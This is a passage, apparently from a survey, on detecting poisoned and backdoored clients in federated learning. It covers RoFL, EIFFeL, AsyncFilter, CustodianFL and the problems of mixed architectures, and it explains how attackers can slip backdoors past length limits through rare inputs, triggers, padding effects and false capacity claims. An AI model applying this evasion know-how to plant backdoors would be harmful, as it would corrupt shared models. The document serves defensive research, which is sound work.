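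RoFL requires a proof that each entry of an update is small, as well as a proof that the squared entries sum to less than B². The second proof is not enough alone because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 100, as in the earlier masking example, an update whose only nonzero entry is 10 would have a squared length of 100, which becomes 0. The update would pass a limit of B = 5 although it is twice as long as allowed.

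*Armadillo* (2025), a newer secure aggregation protocol with a single server, can use a different proof of length. The client finds four whole numbers a₁ to a₄ such that

B² = ‖Δ‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so the four numbers exist exactly when the update is short enough. For the update (4, 3) and B = 6, the remainder is 36 − 25 = 11, which equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². If the squared length were 40, the remainder would be −4, which cannot be a sum of squares. This method also needs a check that the numbers are too small to wrap around.

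A client could also send a small update and spoil the sum through its masks. If client 1 adds 40 and client 2 subtracts 30 instead of 40, the masks leave an error of 10. RoFL detects that the masks do not cancel, but then has to abandon the round and start again with other clients. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a proof that both clients in each pair used the same secret, so the server can identify a client whose masks are inconsistent. It also proves that single parameters stay within the limit without a separate proof for each one, which reduces communication and checking.

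*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale every update to a standard length and commit separately to its original length. In the basic version, the party that combines the updates checks the standard length, so clients must not collude with that party. An extension replaces this check with a proof from the client. The paper also recommends signatures that reveal when the same client submits twice, because a client could otherwise get around the limit on each update by sending many updates.

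The proofs are slow to compute and large to send. In Lycklama and colleagues' measurements, a client running on a server-class machine took 5.5 seconds to prove that each of 8,192 parameters was within a limit, and checking the proof took 0.57 seconds. The client sent about 1.6 MB, although the parameters alone would occupy only 8 KB at the precision used. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a network with 273,000 parameters, each client's proof would take about three minutes to produce and 19 seconds to check.

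RoFL can reduce this overhead by checking only a random sample of the parameters. The server chooses the sample after the client has committed to all of them. If 1% of the 273,000 parameters exceed the limit and the server checks 0.5% of them, it misses the violation about once in a million times. If only one parameter exceeds the limit, the server misses it 99.5% of the time. Sampling does not work for the limit on total length, because a single oversized entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

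### What a length limit stops

A length limit works without identifying anyone because it applies to honest and poisoned clients alike. If m clients have equal weight and f of them are poisoned, the poisoned clients' combined contribution to the average has a length of at most

fB / m

With one poisoned client among 30 and a limit of 1, this is 0.033, whatever the client sends. The other 29 clients can usually outweigh it.

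The server needs a limit close to the normal length of honest updates, which shrinks as training progresses. Lycklama and colleagues ask each client to report the length of its update and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A few false reports have little effect on the median, so clients do not have to prove that their reports are true. The lengths reveal little about the clients' data, but the server does learn slightly more than it would from the sum of the updates alone.

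Without a limit on update size, one client drawn in a single round could plant a backdoor by enlarging its update 30-fold in a digit-recognition task or 100-fold on CIFAR-10. The limit prevented this, and it also stopped a client that took part in every round from making the model read ordinary 7s as 1s or label green cars as birds. It protected less well as the number of attackers grew. In the digit task, the backdoor almost never worked when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were poisoned, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

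The limit was much less effective for rare inputs. A single attacker present in every round had the model misreading European-style 7s half the time after 75 rounds, and labeling Southwest Airlines planes as trucks half the time after 500 rounds. Under the same conditions, backdoors for common inputs worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. Honest clients have many ordinary 7s in their data and keep correcting how the model treats them. They have few or no examples of the rare inputs, so small poisoned contributions can add up.

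This matters for backdoors with artificial triggers, because a trigger turns a common input into a rare one. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common inputs, the attack became much more successful, especially on the digits. The result also contradicts the assumption in *SAFELearning* that a successful attacker must greatly enlarge its updates. A server that relies only on a length limit would accept such a client's updates, because all the client's proofs are valid.

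### Running other checks on hidden updates

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets clients verify one another's updates under the server's supervision. The server can choose any test that applies to one update at a time and uses only public settings.

EIFFeL relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing individually. To share the number 5 so that any two pieces can recover it, a client might choose the line 5 + 3x and hand out its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line and its value at 0, which is 5. Another client could share 2 with the line 2 + x, which gives 3, 4 and 5. If each recipient adds its two pieces, the results are 11, 15 and 19. They lie on the line 7 + 4x, so they reveal the sum 7 without revealing 5 or 2. (In practice, the arithmetic wraps around and the line is usually a more complicated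 curve.)

The procedure has four steps:

1. The server publishes the test.
2. Each client splits its update and a proof that the update passes into pieces, and sends one to each of the other clients.
3. The other clients check the proof using their pieces. The server combines their answers with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some false ones.
4. The clients add up their pieces of the accepted updates, and the server recovers only the total.

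If no clients drop out, EIFFeL's error-correcting code works as long as fewer than about a third of them are malicious. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the server wants to keep bad updates out, though it may try to break the clients' privacy. In a test with 100 clients, 10% of them poisoned, EIFFeL trained a digit recogniser to the same accuracy as training without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The server can remove a bad update and use the rest, so an attacker cannot stop training by failing the test, as it can with BaFFLe.

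Attackers can also run a public test on their own updates before submitting them, so the test excludes only updates that break the stated rule. Because the test checks each update separately, it cannot directly compare clients' updates as Krum and FLAME do.

Those comparisons are possible with multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them having access to the inputs. Suppose two clients have updates of 7 and 3, and the arithmetic wraps at 100. The first client splits 7 into 62 and 45, and the second splits 3 into 91 and 12. Server P receives 62 and 91, and server Q receives 45 and 12. P subtracts 91 from 62 and gets −29, which wraps to 71. Q subtracts 12 from 45 and gets 33. These results add up to 104, which wraps to 4, the difference between the two updates.

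Krum uses the square of that difference. If one server holds a and the other holds b, the square of their sum is a² + 2ab + b². Each server can square its own number, but 2ab depends on both numbers, so the servers have to exchange masked messages. Finding the smallest distance takes further exchanges. For a model with a million parameters, Krum requires 45 million hidden squarings per round with ten clients and about 500 billion with 1,000 clients.

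The servers must also not collude, because together they could reconstruct every update. Lycklama and colleagues consider independent servers hard to arrange in practice. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a private version of FLAME (then called FLguard), but Andreina and colleagues judged that it requires considerable and burdensome changes to federated learning. Even if those changes were easier to make, a private version of a detector would miss at least the same poisoned clients as the original.

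### Controls on the client's own device

The methods so far check an update after training. A system can also control how the client produces the update. Remote attestation can show that a client's enclave ran the official training program and that this run produced the update. PPFL, an earlier system that Rieger and colleagues describe, runs both training and averaging inside enclaves.

Attested training rules out invented updates such as −509, as well as changes to the number of training passes or other settings. The server has to trust the hardware maker and the published program, but does not need to see the update. In CrowdGuard, running models without training them took 19.7 seconds in the enclave, 10.5 seconds on the same processor outside it and 4.8 seconds with a graphics card. Training requires more computation, and many phones and sensors have no enclave that an outside developer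 can use.

The program could also screen the data before training. For images, it could use wavelet scattering, for example, which passes a picture through filters at several scales and orientations, takes the absolute values of the results and averages them, then applies more filters in the same way. The filters are fixed rather than learned, so poisoned data cannot alter them. The result describes the picture's shapes and textures, and the program could set aside examples whose description differs sharply from others with the same label.

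Such a screen is most useful when the client's owner is honest. A hospital might discover that an intruder has altered some of its scans, or that a supplier delivered mislabelled ones. It can then examine the scans themselves, which someone who sees only the updates cannot do. But the screen needs a sound basis for comparison, because if all the pictures labelled "banana" on a device show apples, they will look consistent with one another. A small trigger may also change the averaged description very little.

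This protection is much weaker if the owner is the attacker. Attestation proves only which program ran, so the owner can give a genuine, attested program false data or point the camera at misleading scenes. The owner can also test false examples against the published screen until some pass.

This still makes the attack harder, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that poisoning only the data can require far more clients. The benefit is smaller when the server already limits the length of updates. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests with such a limit, data poisoning was at least 60% as successful as model poisoning, so attestation would have done little to weaken the attack.

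### Is identifying the client worth the cost?

An operator could object that these methods add too much overhead for protection against attacks that nobody has yet documented in a deployed federated system. Supporters of inspection and supporters of length limits answer this objection differently.

Rieger and colleagues defend inspection. If a defence only reduces the effect of poisoning, the attackers stay in the system and can try again in every round, so the defence must succeed every time. A detector that identifies the attackers lets the operator exclude them, and also warn an honest owner whose device is infected. Limiting the influence of updates doesn't make such a warning possible. Half a minute of checking per round adds little time for a group of hospitals that trains for hours.

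Lycklama and colleagues argue that limiting every client's influence is enough for most practical purposes. A limit on the length of each update stops the easiest and most damaging attacks, in which a single client takes over the model in one round, even if the attacker knows the limit. The remaining attacks require poisoned clients to take part repeatedly, which Lycklama and colleagues estimate would mean compromising more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems.

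The better approach depends on how often the same client returns. If the server draws 30 of 100,000 phones each round, an attacker needs about 3,300 phones to have one poisoned client per round on average. Most operators training on phones could reasonably start with a length limit, since it takes less work than testing every model and does not require tracking clients over time. In a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one compromised hospital is present every time and contributes a tenth of the average. Lycklama and colleagues' argument from rare participation does not apply there, and there are few enough clients to test each model separately.

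## Honest clients that look poisoned

Honest clients' updates differ in length and direction even when all clients train the same network. Many detectors measure these same properties, so an inspector that can see every update still has to distinguish poisoning from ordinary differences between honest clients.

### Where honest differences come from

Suppose a model has two parameters and the global model is at (0, 0). Each pass over a client's data moves the client's copy of the model half the remaining distance to the parameters that best fit that data. A typical client, whose best fit is (8, 8), covers three quarters of the distance in two passes and reports (6, 6). The other three clients below are also honest.

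| Client | Best fit | Starting point | Passes | Update | Length | Cosine with the typical update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (8, 8) | (0, 0) | 2 | (6, 6) | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Different data | (8, −4) | (0, 0) | 2 | (6, −3) | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| More training | (8, 8) | (0, 0) | 4 | (7.5, 7.5) | 10.6 | 1.00 |
| Late report | (8, 8) | (−4, 4) | 2 | (9, 3) | 9.5 | 0.89 |

If an honest client's data differ from other clients' data, this mainly changes the direction of its update, while more training makes the update longer. Long training can also change the direction, because the client adapts more closely to its own data. A client with more data takes more steps per pass over it, so it effectively trains for longer. A client that reports late started from an older global model, which changes both the direction and the length of its update.

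*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how these differences affect detection. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, sampled ten per round and had one client plant a backdoor. That client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients and did not stand out in direction. Honest clients with longer and more variable updates caused more false alarms.

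### A client that alone holds a rare class

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to sort scans into four diagnoses, and only one of them treats patients with the fourth, a rare disease. That hospital's update strongly changes the part of the final layer that produces the fourth diagnosis. A poisoned hospital that wants every scan with a certain mark to receive the fourth diagnosis could send an update that strongly changes the same part, so both hospitals would be outliers.

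The model's error on a client's own data is not enough to distinguish an honest client with rare data from a poisoned one. *FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher errors than common clients. Giving high-error clients more weight helps those with rare data but also increases the influence of wrong labels, while giving them less weight does the reverse.

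A client's history helps the server detect poisoning only if the client's behaviour changes. The specialist hospital sends unusual updates every round, but so does an attacker that has been present from the start. The server could use scans of the rare disease to check that the hospital's model recognises it, but the server rarely has any. Even if the model passed, the hospital could have trained it on real patients and also planted a backdoor.

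The server can also provoke a difference between poisoned clients and honest ones that resemble them. In Coward, a detector by Li and colleagues, the server plants a harmless backdoor, called a watermark, in the global model before sending it out. It uses unrelated images, so it needs no client data. Li and colleagues found that planting a new backdoor suppresses an earlier one, so a client that trains on a trigger should erase the watermark, while an honest client should largely preserve it. They report significantly fewer misjudged honest clients than with an earlier detector that also planted a pattern. However, long training on unusual data might also erase the watermark, and the server would then risk misjudging an honest client that holds such data.

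Otherwise, the server needs information from outside the updates. A second hospital that treats the same disease could confirm the pattern, or someone the specialist hospital trusts could inspect its scans.

### A lower bound on learning from unequal clients

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this problem limits every training method. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server.

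Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, x. For nine of them the error is x²/2, so their best value is 0. The tenth reports as if its error were (x − 10)²/2, which has a best value of 10. The best value for all ten is 1 if the tenth client is honest, but if it is poisoned and imitating such a client, the best value for the nine honest ones is 0. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it must choose the same x. The safest choice is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the best value in both cases.

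The general result is that for any training method there are clients for which

E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

- f is the average error of the honest clients, and x is the set of parameters that the method returns.
- ∇f(x) is the gradient of f at x, which is zero at the best parameters. E averages over any random choices the method makes.
- δ is the largest share of clients that may be poisoned.
- ζ² is a limit on data heterogeneity. The squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient must not exceed ζ² on average.
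- Ω means "at least a constant times". The constant in the proof is 1/4.

In the example, the squared gradient at x = 0.5 is 0.25 in both situations. With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 9, the formula gives a minimum of 0.225.

The proof means that an inspector that sees only the clients' reports cannot be right in both situations. If it flags the tenth client, it raises a false alarm in one, and if it doesn't, it misses a poisoned client in the other. More rounds or more computing power would not help, because the poisoned client can keep imitating an honest one.

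But the bound describes the worst case, so it does not imply that most poisoned clients are undetectable. To do more harm than an honest outlier could, a poisoned client has to send an update that no honest client would send. The bound also concerns the model's average error, which a backdoor may barely change, and Karimireddy and colleagues do not consider backdoors. It does not apply if an inspector can examine the client's data.

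Karimireddy and colleagues give a training method whose remaining error matches the bound up to a constant, although it does not identify any clients.

They also describe a way around the bound, which is to use a network large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, which makes attempts to derail training easier to see. This is impossible in the one-parameter example because no single x suits all ten clients. It could work for the specialist hospital, but only if the server keeps accepting the hospital's updates long enough for the model to learn the rare disease.

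### Tests with uneven data

Excluding honest clients can do harm even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest clients on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. They compared accuracy when every client had the same mix of digits and when the mixes differed:

| Method | Same mix | Different mixes | Different mixes, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
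| Plain averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |

When clients held different mixes of digits, models trained with Krum or the median learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups, here pairs, before applying Krum or the median. This makes the inputs more alike, but a poisoned update contaminates its group's average, so pairing can double the share of poisoned inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all.

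Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, studied how uneven data affect backdoors. They measured unevenness with an index:

HI = 1 − (c − 1) / (C − 1)

C is the number of labels in the dataset and c is the most labels any client may hold. On CIFAR-10, the index is 0 if clients may hold all ten labels, 0.67 if they may hold four and 1 if each holds only one. The experiments used 200 clients for CIFAR-10, 179 for handwritten characters and 50 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. In the main tests, half the clients in each round were poisoned, far more than most detectors assume.

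Uneven data made backdoors work less often and less predictably, but attackers who adapted to it regained much of their success. The differences between honest clients also made the attackers harder to detect. Zawad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each client's final layer and that of the previous global model. As the data became more uneven, the honest clients' similarities fell, in some cases below those of the poisoned clients.

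One tested remedy is to make each client wait before the server can choose it again. On handwritten characters, the backdoor worked 87% of the time with a minimum gap of 10 rounds and 16% with a gap of 20. The wait limits the damage, but it also makes it harder for detectors such as FLDetector and FedMAST to build up a client's history.

### Late reports

In asynchronous training, the server updates the global model as soon as enough reports arrive. A slow client's report may therefore be based on a global model that is several versions old. In *AsyncFilter*, Kang and Li (2024) found that models trained from different versions can differ from each other more than poisoned models differ from honest ones, even when all clients have similar data.

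For example, suppose three honest clients submit one-parameter models of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 on time, and three others submit 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 late. A poisoned client submits 8.0 on time, which is exactly the average of all seven models. But the four on-time models average 9.5, and the poisoned one is 1.5 away from that average, while the three honest ones are at most 0.7 away.

Kang and Li's detector, AsyncFilter, uses this idea:

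1. It groups the submitted models by how many versions behind their starting points were.
2. It keeps a running average for each group across rounds.
3. It scores each model by its distance from its group's average.
4. It sorts the scores into three clusters. The server accepts the lowest, rejects the highest and lets the middle one contribute later.

When the server sorts clients into three clusters, the middle one is meant for honest clients with unusual data and for weak attackers. On clothing images, three clusters gave higher accuracy than two under all four attacks tested, because with two the server rejected too many honest clients.

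In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were poisoned, and the server updated the model after every 40 reports. The attackers tried to lower the model's overall accuracy. On CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, accuracy under one attack was 26.3% without a defence, 53.2% with AsyncFilter and 10.3% with FLDetector, which was not designed for late reports.

Kang and Li report no false alarm rates, but their tests without any attackers give an idea of what false alarms do to accuracy:

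| Images | No defence | FLDetector | AsyncFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.0% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| Clothing | 86.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 84.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 56.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% |

AsyncFilter always has a highest cluster to reject, even when every client is honest. This did little harm in most of these tests. But when the clothing images were divided much more unevenly among clients, the model was less accurate with AsyncFilter than with no defence under two of the four attacks (60.4% versus 63.4%, and 69.0% versus 73.7%).

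### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common poisoning is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned clients and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If 1% of 1,000 clients are poisoned, only 9.5 of its 59 flags are correct on average, or about 16%:

| Poisoned clients among 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
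| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

With 10 poisoned clients, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1% for most flags to be correct. Many experiments poison 20% or more of the clients, which makes a detector's flags look much more trustworthy than they would be with few attackers.

Waiting for a second flag before excluding a client helps only if the detector doesn't flag the same honest clients each time. If its mistakes were independent from round to round, it would flag about 9.0 poisoned clients and 2.5 honest ones twice, and 78% of exclusions would be correct. But an honest client with unusual data is unusual in every round. If the same 49.5 honest clients were flagged both times, only about 15% of exclusions would be correct. In the test by Li and colleagues, false alarms fell more often on honest clients with longer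 and more variable updates.

### Who is wrongly excluded

Honest clients whose data differ most from everyone else's are most at risk of being mistaken for poisoned ones. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Slow devices have a similar problem. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a model trained mostly on reports from faster clients will represent the slower ones poorly.

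Rejecting an honest client can also make it look more suspicious. In the two-parameter example, suppose the server keeps rejecting the client with different data until the global model reaches (8, 8), the best fit for the others. The other clients' updates shrink to zero. The rejected client is now 12 away from its own best fit instead of 8.9, so its next update has length 9.0 instead of 6.7.

Overall accuracy may barely change, because the excluded clients contribute few of the test examples. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting differences between clients alongside accuracy and attack success. It also recommends repeating tests with different degrees of unevenness, numbers of attackers and rules for late reports.

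### Detectors that wait for a sign of attack

If attacks are rare, a detector could avoid most false alarms by staying inactive until something looks wrong. Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, presented a detector of this type, CustodianFL, in February 2026. It has two stages:

1. The server calculates the cosine between each submitted model and the last global model, and between the submitted model and the same client's previous one. If all the cosines are above a threshold, it accepts every model.
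2. If any cosine is below the threshold, the server measures how far each model lies from the last global model. It removes those whose distance exceeds μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances.

With a threshold of 0.5, the first stage made the right decision at least 93% of the time in tests with 4 of 10 clients poisoned. When the attackers submitted random parameters, which are easy to recognise, CustodianFL caught all 400 poisoned models over 100 rounds and removed no honest ones.

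The default value of λ is also 0.5, which is risky if the second stage starts by mistake. Han and colleagues prove that the chance of removing an honest client falls quickly as λ rises, assuming that the distances follow a normal distribution. At λ = 0.5, their formula guarantees only that this chance is below 70%. The actual figure for a normal distribution is 31%, and it falls to 2.3% at λ = 2. But as with LayerCAM-AE, a high threshold can miss every attacker when there are many of them. If 4 of 10 clients are poisoned, a λ of 2 could miss all four.

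The second stage is also more likely to start by mistake as the number of clients grows, because one unusual client is enough to trigger it. If each honest client has an independent 1% chance of falling below the threshold, the second stage starts by mistake in about 10% of rounds with ten clients and 63% with 100. Late reports could also trigger it, and Han and colleagues say CustodianFL does not support asynchronous training.

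CustodianFL also gives clients some protection against a dishonest server. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the detection procedure. Producing the proof takes 33 to 100 seconds, depending on the network, and clients can check it in 3 milliseconds. An excluded hospital could confirm that the server had applied the published rule, but would still have no way to show that its unusual data were genuine.

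## What different client architectures do to detection

So far we have assumed that every client trains a copy of the same network, so each number in one update has a counterpart in all the others. Weak devices make this difficult. *PracMHBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mixed architectures on small devices, notes that training the image network VGG16 takes more than 8 GB of memory even with eight images at a time. An operator can exclude the clients that cannot train the chosen network, shrink the network until every client can train it, or let clients train different networks. The last option creates architecture heterogeneity, which breaks many of the comparisons that detectors rely on.

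### Three kinds of architecture heterogeneity

In the mildest case, the server keeps one full network and cuts a smaller one out of it for each weaker device. These are nested submodels. Alam, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FedRolex*, compare three ways of choosing the units that a client trains. Suppose a layer has K units, numbered from 0, and a client can train a share β of them. It then gets βK units, rounded down:

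| Method | Units the client trains in round j | Example: K = 8, β = 0.5, j = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HeteroFL, FjORD | Always the first βK | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Federated Dropout | A new random choice each round | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| FedRolex | βK units starting at number j, wrapping around at the end | 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The client trains the weights that connect its units and returns an update for those weights only. The server averages each parameter p over the set Hₚ of clients that trained it in this round:

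Δₚ = (1 / |Hₚ|) Σₖ Δₖ,ₚ  (k in Hₚ)

A parameter that no client trained keeps its previous value. Submodels can also differ in depth, in which case those of weaker clients lack some of the top layers.

In the second case, clients train separate networks from one family, such as ResNet-18 on one device and ResNet-101 on another. The two networks have similar building blocks but different numbers of layers, and neither is part of the other. In the third case, the networks are unrelated. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* gives the example of a powerful client that uses a convolutional network and a small camera that converts its images into sequences for a recurrent network.

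When clients train networks with unrelated architectures, the server cannot average their parameters, so the clients usually send low-rank adapters or predictions on shared inputs. Anyone looking for poisoned clients has to compare those adapters or predictions.

### Whether deployed systems mix architectures

Published accounts of large deployed systems describe clients that all train the same network. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) explains how Google used Federated Averaging (FedAvg) to combine phones' weights into one global model. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that FedAvg and its variants were still among the most popular algorithms in practice, with models limited to about 10 to 20 million parameters. In September 2025, Guo, Liu and colleagues believed their study was the first to examine how mixed-architecture methods would perform under the limits of real devices.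 This suggests that few operators, if any, were using such methods.

Two papers give reasons to expect more mixing of client architectures. *Moss* (2025) argues that manufacturers adapt networks to their own hardware and that a network small enough for every device would waste the stronger ones. *Towards Diverse Device Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Task Arithmetic Knowledge Integration* (2024) calls nested submodels impractical because a device built for one architecture may not support the others. However, Google's newer Gboard system trains in an enclave on the server, so the network no longer has to fit on the phone.

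How much an operator gains by mixing depends on the task. Alam and colleagues compared nested submodels with two settings in which all clients trained equal networks. In the mixed setting, clients had between one sixteenth and all of the units in each layer. These are the accuracies they report:

| Task | All clients train the smallest network | HeteroFL | FedRolex | All clients train the full network |
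|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 38.8% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven data | 12.7% | 52.4% | 56.6% | 60.9% |
| Predicting the next word | 27.3% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 29.8% |

For word prediction, the smallest network was as accurate as HeteroFL and only about two percentage points less accurate than FedRolex. An operator with such a task could give every client the smallest network and keep using ordinary detectors. On the image tasks, this would lose much more accuracy, although a somewhat larger network might narrow the gap.

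### Padding makes honest clients look unusual

To compare updates from nested submodels of different sizes, a server might fill the missing entries with zeros so that every update has the same length. Suppose the full network has eight parameters, and smaller clients hold the first four or the first two. Every honest client reports 1 for each parameter it holds. One poisoned client with the full network reports 1 for the first seven parameters and -1 for the last.

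| Client | Update after padding | Length | Cosine with the honest full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 8 entries | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Honest, 4 entries | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Honest, 2 entries | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned, 8 entries | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | 2.83 | 0.75 |

The poisoned update is more similar to the honest full update than either of the smaller honest updates is. If six honest clients held all eight entries and four other honest clients held only two, FLAME would probably keep the six as its majority group and reject the other four.

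When the entries in honest updates are all about the same size, the cosine between a full update and a padded one is the square root of the share of parameters the smaller client holds. That share falls quickly as networks get narrower, because each weight connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. A client with half the units in both layers has a quarter of the weights between them, so the cosine is 0.50. With a sixteenth of the units, it has 1/256 of the weights, and the cosine is 0.06.

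If device size follows income, a detector that treats small submodels as outliers would mainly discard the data of poorer households. Alam and colleagues used household incomes to simulate a realistic mix of devices, and gave the smallest network to households earning less than $75,000.

Length limits have a similar problem. Lycklama and colleagues set their limit at 1.5 times the median length. If most clients hold two of the eight entries, the median is 1.41 and the limit is 2.12, so an honest client with the full network exceeds it. If most clients hold all eight, the limit is 4.24, and a poisoned client with only two entries can make each three times as large as an honest client's. The server can correct this by setting a separate limit for each network size, in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters.

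### Parameters that few clients hold

Nested submodels also give some clients more influence over certain parameters. Suppose three of ten clients hold the full network and the other seven hold only its inner part. If the only two poisoned clients are among the three, they make up 20% of the clients that train the inner parameters but 67% of those that train the outer ones.

Suppose the honest value for an outer parameter is 1, and two of ten clients are poisoned and report −5. If all ten clients hold the parameter, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1. If only three hold it, including both poisoned clients, the average is −3 and the median is −5. The median usually resists a minority of attackers, but here it returns the poisoned value because the attackers are a majority of the holders.

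*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem in rounds where the server randomly draws more poisoned clients than honest ones. If the server has only what clients sent in that round, no aggregation rule can reliably tell the two groups apart. With nested submodels, poisoned clients can outnumber honest ones on part of the model even when a large majority of the round's clients are honest.

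If the server gave the three full networks to clients at random, both poisoned clients would receive one in 1 of 15 cases. The assignment could also change between rounds. *Exploring System-Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Dynamic Model Selection* (2024) points out that the same phone may have a different amount of free memory each time it checks in. If the server assigned the sizes at random again every round, the chance of at least one such case in 50 rounds would be about 97%. An attacker may not have to rely on chance, because some systems let clients state their own capacity, and a poisoned client can claim to be powerful enough for the full network.

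FedRolex moves the window of units each round. Three clients with the full network would still be the only ones training some parameters in every round, but those parameters would differ from round to round. (This follows from the formula, which starts every client's window at the same unit. In the paper's illustration, the windows of large and small clients start at different units.) Smaller honest clients would later train the parameters that the attackers had changed, and might undo some of the damage. This protection would be a side effect, since Alam and colleagues designed the window to train all parameters evenly.

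The moving window also makes a client's history harder to use. In a layer of 64 units, a client that trains half of them trains the other half 32 rounds later. FLDetector, which predicts a client's next report from its previous one, would have no earlier values for some of the entries it must predict.

### Layers and neurons without a counterpart

A client that trains a submodel without the top layers may lack some layers that FedMAST measures. According to *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, FedMAST replaces a value it cannot calculate with the round's median, so a missing layer might be treated as normal.

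Even two layers with the same shape may not be comparable. Suppose client A's network has two hidden units, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Client B's network is the same except that the two units are in the opposite order. Written as lists, the incoming weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) for A and (0, 1, 1, 0) for B. The cosine similarity between the lists is 0, although the two networks give the same answer to every input.

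Clients that start from the same parameters largely avoid this problem, because unit 5 in one copy begins as unit 5 in all the others. Nested submodels keep this advantage, but members of a network family usually lack it because each has its own starting parameters. Cutting or padding their updates to the same length therefore would not make them comparable.

In unrelated networks, even the roles of the parameters differ, so the distance between their values has no useful meaning. For example, a convolutional filter responds to a pattern in a small region of an image, while a recurrent weight determines how the network carries information from one step of a sequence to the next.

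### Comparing only what clients have in common

With nested submodels, an inspector can compare each pair of clients on the entries both trained. In the example with eight parameters, every pair of honest clients then has a cosine of 1, whatever their sizes. But the poisoned client also has a cosine of 1 with the smaller clients, because it changed only the last entry, which they do not have. Only comparing it with other clients that have the full network can expose it, and if most of those are poisoned, the comparison fails again.

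The method also depends on how the server chooses the submodels. Under HeteroFL, a larger client's model contains all of a smaller client's parameters. Under Federated Dropout, two clients that each train a random half of the units share on average only a sixteenth of the weights between two layers. Distances calculated from so few entries are less reliable, and the inspector has to scale them before comparing one pair of clients with another.

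Honest clients' updates may also differ in the entries they share. A narrow network does the same job with fewer units, so training may move its parameters differently from the same parameters in a wide network. Alam and colleagues call this mismatch between the client's network and the server's a source of drift separate from uneven data. This drift adds to the normal variation that can hide a poisoned client.

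### Comparing clients of the same size

An inspector can instead group clients that train the same network and compare each client only with others in its group. Updates within a group have the same length and layers, so any detector from the earlier sections could run there. This also works for separate families or unrelated networks, as long as several clients use each network and start from the same parameters.

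However, the groups may be too small. In Alam and colleagues' CIFAR tests, the server drew ten clients per round across five model sizes, an average of two per size. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients in a group to tolerate one poisoned client. With three clients (n) and one assumed attacker (f), Krum cannot calculate a score because the number of neighbours to consider, n − f − 2, is zero.

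The median-based score used by FedMAST and AlignIns can be calculated for three clients, but it raises many false alarms because two of the three values often lie close together by chance, which makes the third look extreme. If the values of honest clients follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 3 flags a client in about a third of all groups of three, or one honest client in nine. In a very large group, it flags about one honest client in 370.

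Larger systems have more clients of each model size to compare. In the word-prediction test, Alam and colleagues drew 200 clients per round, or about 40 per size. An operator can also make each group larger by offering fewer sizes. But poisoned clients can still gather in one group, especially if they can choose their model size. If ten hospitals each used a different network architecture, none would have a peer for comparison.

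### FedHAN: filling gaps from earlier rounds

Wang, Ye and colleagues, in *FedHAN*, designed a detector for clients with nested submodels that also report at different times. Each client tells the server what width it can train. The server multiplies the global model by a mask, a list with a 1 for each parameter the client should train and a 0 for the rest. It then inspects the updates as follows:

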